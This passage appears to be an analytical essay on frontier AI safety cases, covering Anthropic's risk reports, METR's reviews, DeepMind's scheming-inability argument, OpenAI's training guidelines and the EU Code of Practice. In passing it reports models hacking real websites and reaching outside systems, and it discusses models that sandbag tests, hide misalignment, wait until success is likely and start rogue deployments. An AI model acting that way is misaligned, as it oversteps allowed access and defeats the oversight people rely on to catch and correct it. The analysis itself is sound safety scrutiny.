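Claim 1 matters most because the others depend on it. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and found none, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. The company also expects to catch a misaligned model before it does lasting damage, which assumes that the model can't act undetected. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Claim 1 is like the cloud developer's server list, where one error could defeat both arguments that relied on it.

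Most of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which models reasoned poorly without writing their thoughts down, or were clumsy at disguising their actions. A model that was good at concealment might also do badly on these tests on purpose, although thezvi thinks some newer evidence from inside the models makes this less of a worry. He agrees that the claim is probably true for now. His stronger objection is that Anthropic may not notice trouble of any kind. In its own evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Although the models weren't trying to hide, the company found out only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI.

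The scope also seems to have changed between the two reports. In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" in the threat it described. The August version excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to thezvi. A narrower scope should lower a rating, so the company's view may have changed more than the rise from "very low" to "low" suggests. The same exclusion would remove most of the cloud agent's risk, because a faulty change that takes down the network is usually an honest mistake.

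### Leaning on earlier models

Anthropic's case that its newest models are free of severe misalignment relies heavily on evidence from earlier models. It trains each model in roughly the same way as the last, and it has seen no severe misalignment in the earlier ones while observing them do a great deal of real work. It has also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their misalignment was obvious, so the company thinks it would have noticed a similar fault that arose by accident. It became less sure of this after the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face.

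This is probably better evidence than a laboratory test, since the models did real work for people with no reason to stage anything. But its strength depends on how many earlier models there were and how similar they are to the new one. Suppose there were 20, all free of the fault. An observer with no other information would give the next model a 1 in 22 chance of having the fault, or about 4.5%, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini use for a development method's past successes. Few people would call that "very low" for a fault that could lead to a catastrophe, so the rest of Anthropic's confidence has to come from other evidence.

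The earlier models were also less capable. thezvi describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several releases' worth of progress, while Model 2 is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The earlier models' record is therefore a fairly good guide to Model 2, and a better one than it was to Mythos Preview. He also argues that a model that understands the consequences of getting caught has no reason to misbehave until it is likely to succeed, so a long run of good behaviour could end without warning. Anthropic lists abrupt changes with scale among its concerns.

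In February, Anthropic said that its expectations from before training, its alignment findings, its safeguards and its findings about the model's limits were all "load-bearing", and that a substantial change in any of them could raise the risk substantially. This helps readers judge when to stop relying on the rating, and by August the models' limits had clearly changed.

### METR agrees, for other reasons

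METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment for Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and other unpublished material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it could have missed more.

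METR acknowledges that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new show of ability. If that period was five weeks, the formula for clean records gives a 50% chance of another five weeks without such an event, and 95% confidence of avoiding one for less than two days.

In most of Anthropic's pathways, a model quietly damages safety research or plants a flaw for a later model to exploit, and the catastrophe comes afterwards. Five weeks without visible harm are what one would expect even if this were happening. They are better evidence about the model's abilities, because millions of users would probably have revealed any startling ability by then. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

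METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

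METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Even if 15 randomly chosen people all say no, up to 18% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. All 15 could also be wrong. The argument also left out the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

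METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. METR's agreement is reassuring about whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but Anthropic's argument failed as a safety case, because it should have convinced a sceptical reader by itself and instead needed a reviewer to supply the missing evidence.

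The August report introduces CoBench, a test in which a model tries to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, thezvi reports.

Anthropic's policy also has a numerical threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company found its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. These numbers measure ability and speed, and someone still has to judge what they imply about catastrophe. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

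METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) later assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them, a much more direct look than outsiders usually get. Its main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Company reports still rely largely on self-reporting, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

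### Google DeepMind and "severe harm"

Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to do severe harm by scheming. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two, so DeepMind concluded that it can't do such harm.

An inability argument is easier to make than an argument that a model has good aims, because showing that the model lacks one necessary ability is enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), which used Assurance 2.0, praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and about some of the ways it could fail. DeepMind also published its tests for others to use.

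DeepMind's safety case never defines "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers thought the developer has to state what scale of harm it means until society agrees. They set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.

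The reviewers' best counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage, which seems to refute the claim about stealth because it was severe by their threshold and involved no stealth. DeepMind could reply that a few days of cancelled flights did not significantly harm humanity, and neither side can settle the disagreement without a definition of significant harm.

The comparison with human employees is also weak. DeepMind labels the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph on how well oversight has worked in the past. That paragraph may well be right about people, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, and they may all make the same mistake.

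DeepMind cites expert consensus and two sources for the claim that a scheming model needs situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that this evidence shows only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The argument depends on a minimum level below which a model is harmless, and the evidence doesn't establish one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also describes an attempt to weigh the test results with measures like Good's. The two reviewers who did this found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". That is unsurprising, because Good's measure requires the probability that a model with top human-level stealth would fail DeepMind's tests, and nobody has such a model to test.

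The reviewers could judge how careful the safety case should be without using a probability of disaster. They used the car industry's three criteria of severity, exposure and controllability. They assumed that severity was high. Exposure could also be high if staff used the model on products such as Search and Android, and it was uncertain whether anyone could control a model that got around its oversight. This suggested high criticality, which calls for strong evidence. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research.

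### OpenAI and models still in training

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply the idea earlier, before a model is finished. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, the month before, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

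A safety case for training has to cover a model that changes during the run. Even the most recent tests are of an earlier version, and training is meant to make the model more capable than that version. The developer therefore has to argue about what the model might become before the next check, so any risk score is a forecast. Anthropic has a milder version of this problem when it reviews a model before internal use, because most of the test results come from earlier versions.

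The guidelines address this partly through procedure. A colleague writes a dissent report, and every senior reviewer has a veto. One advantage of a veto over an agreed threshold is that the reviewers don't have to agree on what "acceptable" means, because the strictest of them decides.

The protection this gives depends on how independent the reviewers are. If five people each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one will notice it. If all five read the same summary of the same tests, that chance could be much closer to 30%. The reviewers also work for a company that has paid for the run and is waiting for the result. The dissent report is a sensible precaution against that, provided its writer can see the raw evidence and doesn't suffer for a strong dissent.

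### Words or numbers

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the best defence of verbal ratings in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which outlines an argument that an AI system lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The argument's top-level claim, that there is "no unacceptable cyber risk", includes no figure. They thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical threshold, and that linking test scores to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. They accepted that a verbal threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation but considered it the most intellectually honest choice at the time.

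The template uses words such as "low" only where no measurements are available. Anyone can check its lower-level claims, such as that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks. Later results support this caution about numbers, since the human experts and language models in Murray and colleagues' study sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten on the same quantity. A number is also easy to quote without its caveats. A newspaper can print "1 in 10,000" and omit the five assumptions behind it, whereas "low" at least doesn't look like a measurement.

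Critics answer that verbal ratings obscure the difference between a risk of 0.01% and one of 1%. Readers could take METR's "plausibly" to mean either, or something far higher. If four companies each run the same yearly risk of a disaster for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.4% when the yearly risk is 0.01%, and about 33% when it is 1%. A government would respond very differently to those two figures, yet a company could honestly describe either yearly risk as "low".

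Verbal ratings also make it hard to notice a change in estimated risk. When the cloud agent's developer learns that the undo tool runs on the wrong servers, its estimate rises tenfold and crosses the limit. If it had reported only that the risk was "very low", it might have seen no reason to change the report. Verbal ratings can't be added up either. Goemans and colleagues require a separate claim that many acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one, which seems difficult to show without at least rough figures.

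Critics of verbal risk levels have the stronger argument, provided that the numbers are ranges. Goemans and colleagues object to a false appearance of precision, which a range such as "somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100" avoids. A developer that can't narrow its range should say so, because a range that extends past the limit shows that the safety case hasn't yet succeeded, which the word "low" would conceal. The main drawback of publishing ranges is political. Critics will quote the upper end while the company quotes the lower, and a company that publishes an upper end of 1% will look worse than a competitor that only calls its risk "low".

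Stating a numerical threshold doesn't guarantee that a developer will follow it, though. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, thezvi expects that Anthropic or another leading company would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects that these companies would act on an obvious danger that the threshold had missed. He takes their documents seriously but no longer expects the companies to follow them to the letter.

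### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. For example, a company can give a score of "moderate" or a table that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

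The Code is stricter about the decision that follows. Before assessing a model, a company must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do, and explain which tiers it would accept and why. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this finding and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Naming these conditions is close to having a rule for when an assumption lapses, which is missing from Wisakanto and colleagues' log.

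Companies have started to write single documents to comply with several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones, although California's definition sets numerical thresholds for deaths and damage and the EU's does not. Readers therefore have to check which law each passage is about.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment and for changes in the model. A company that estimates risk numerically can show its margin as the ratio of the estimate to the limit, as the cloud agent's developer did when its first estimate was half the limit. A company that rates a risk "low" and accepts risks up to "medium" has to explain how far apart those two levels are.
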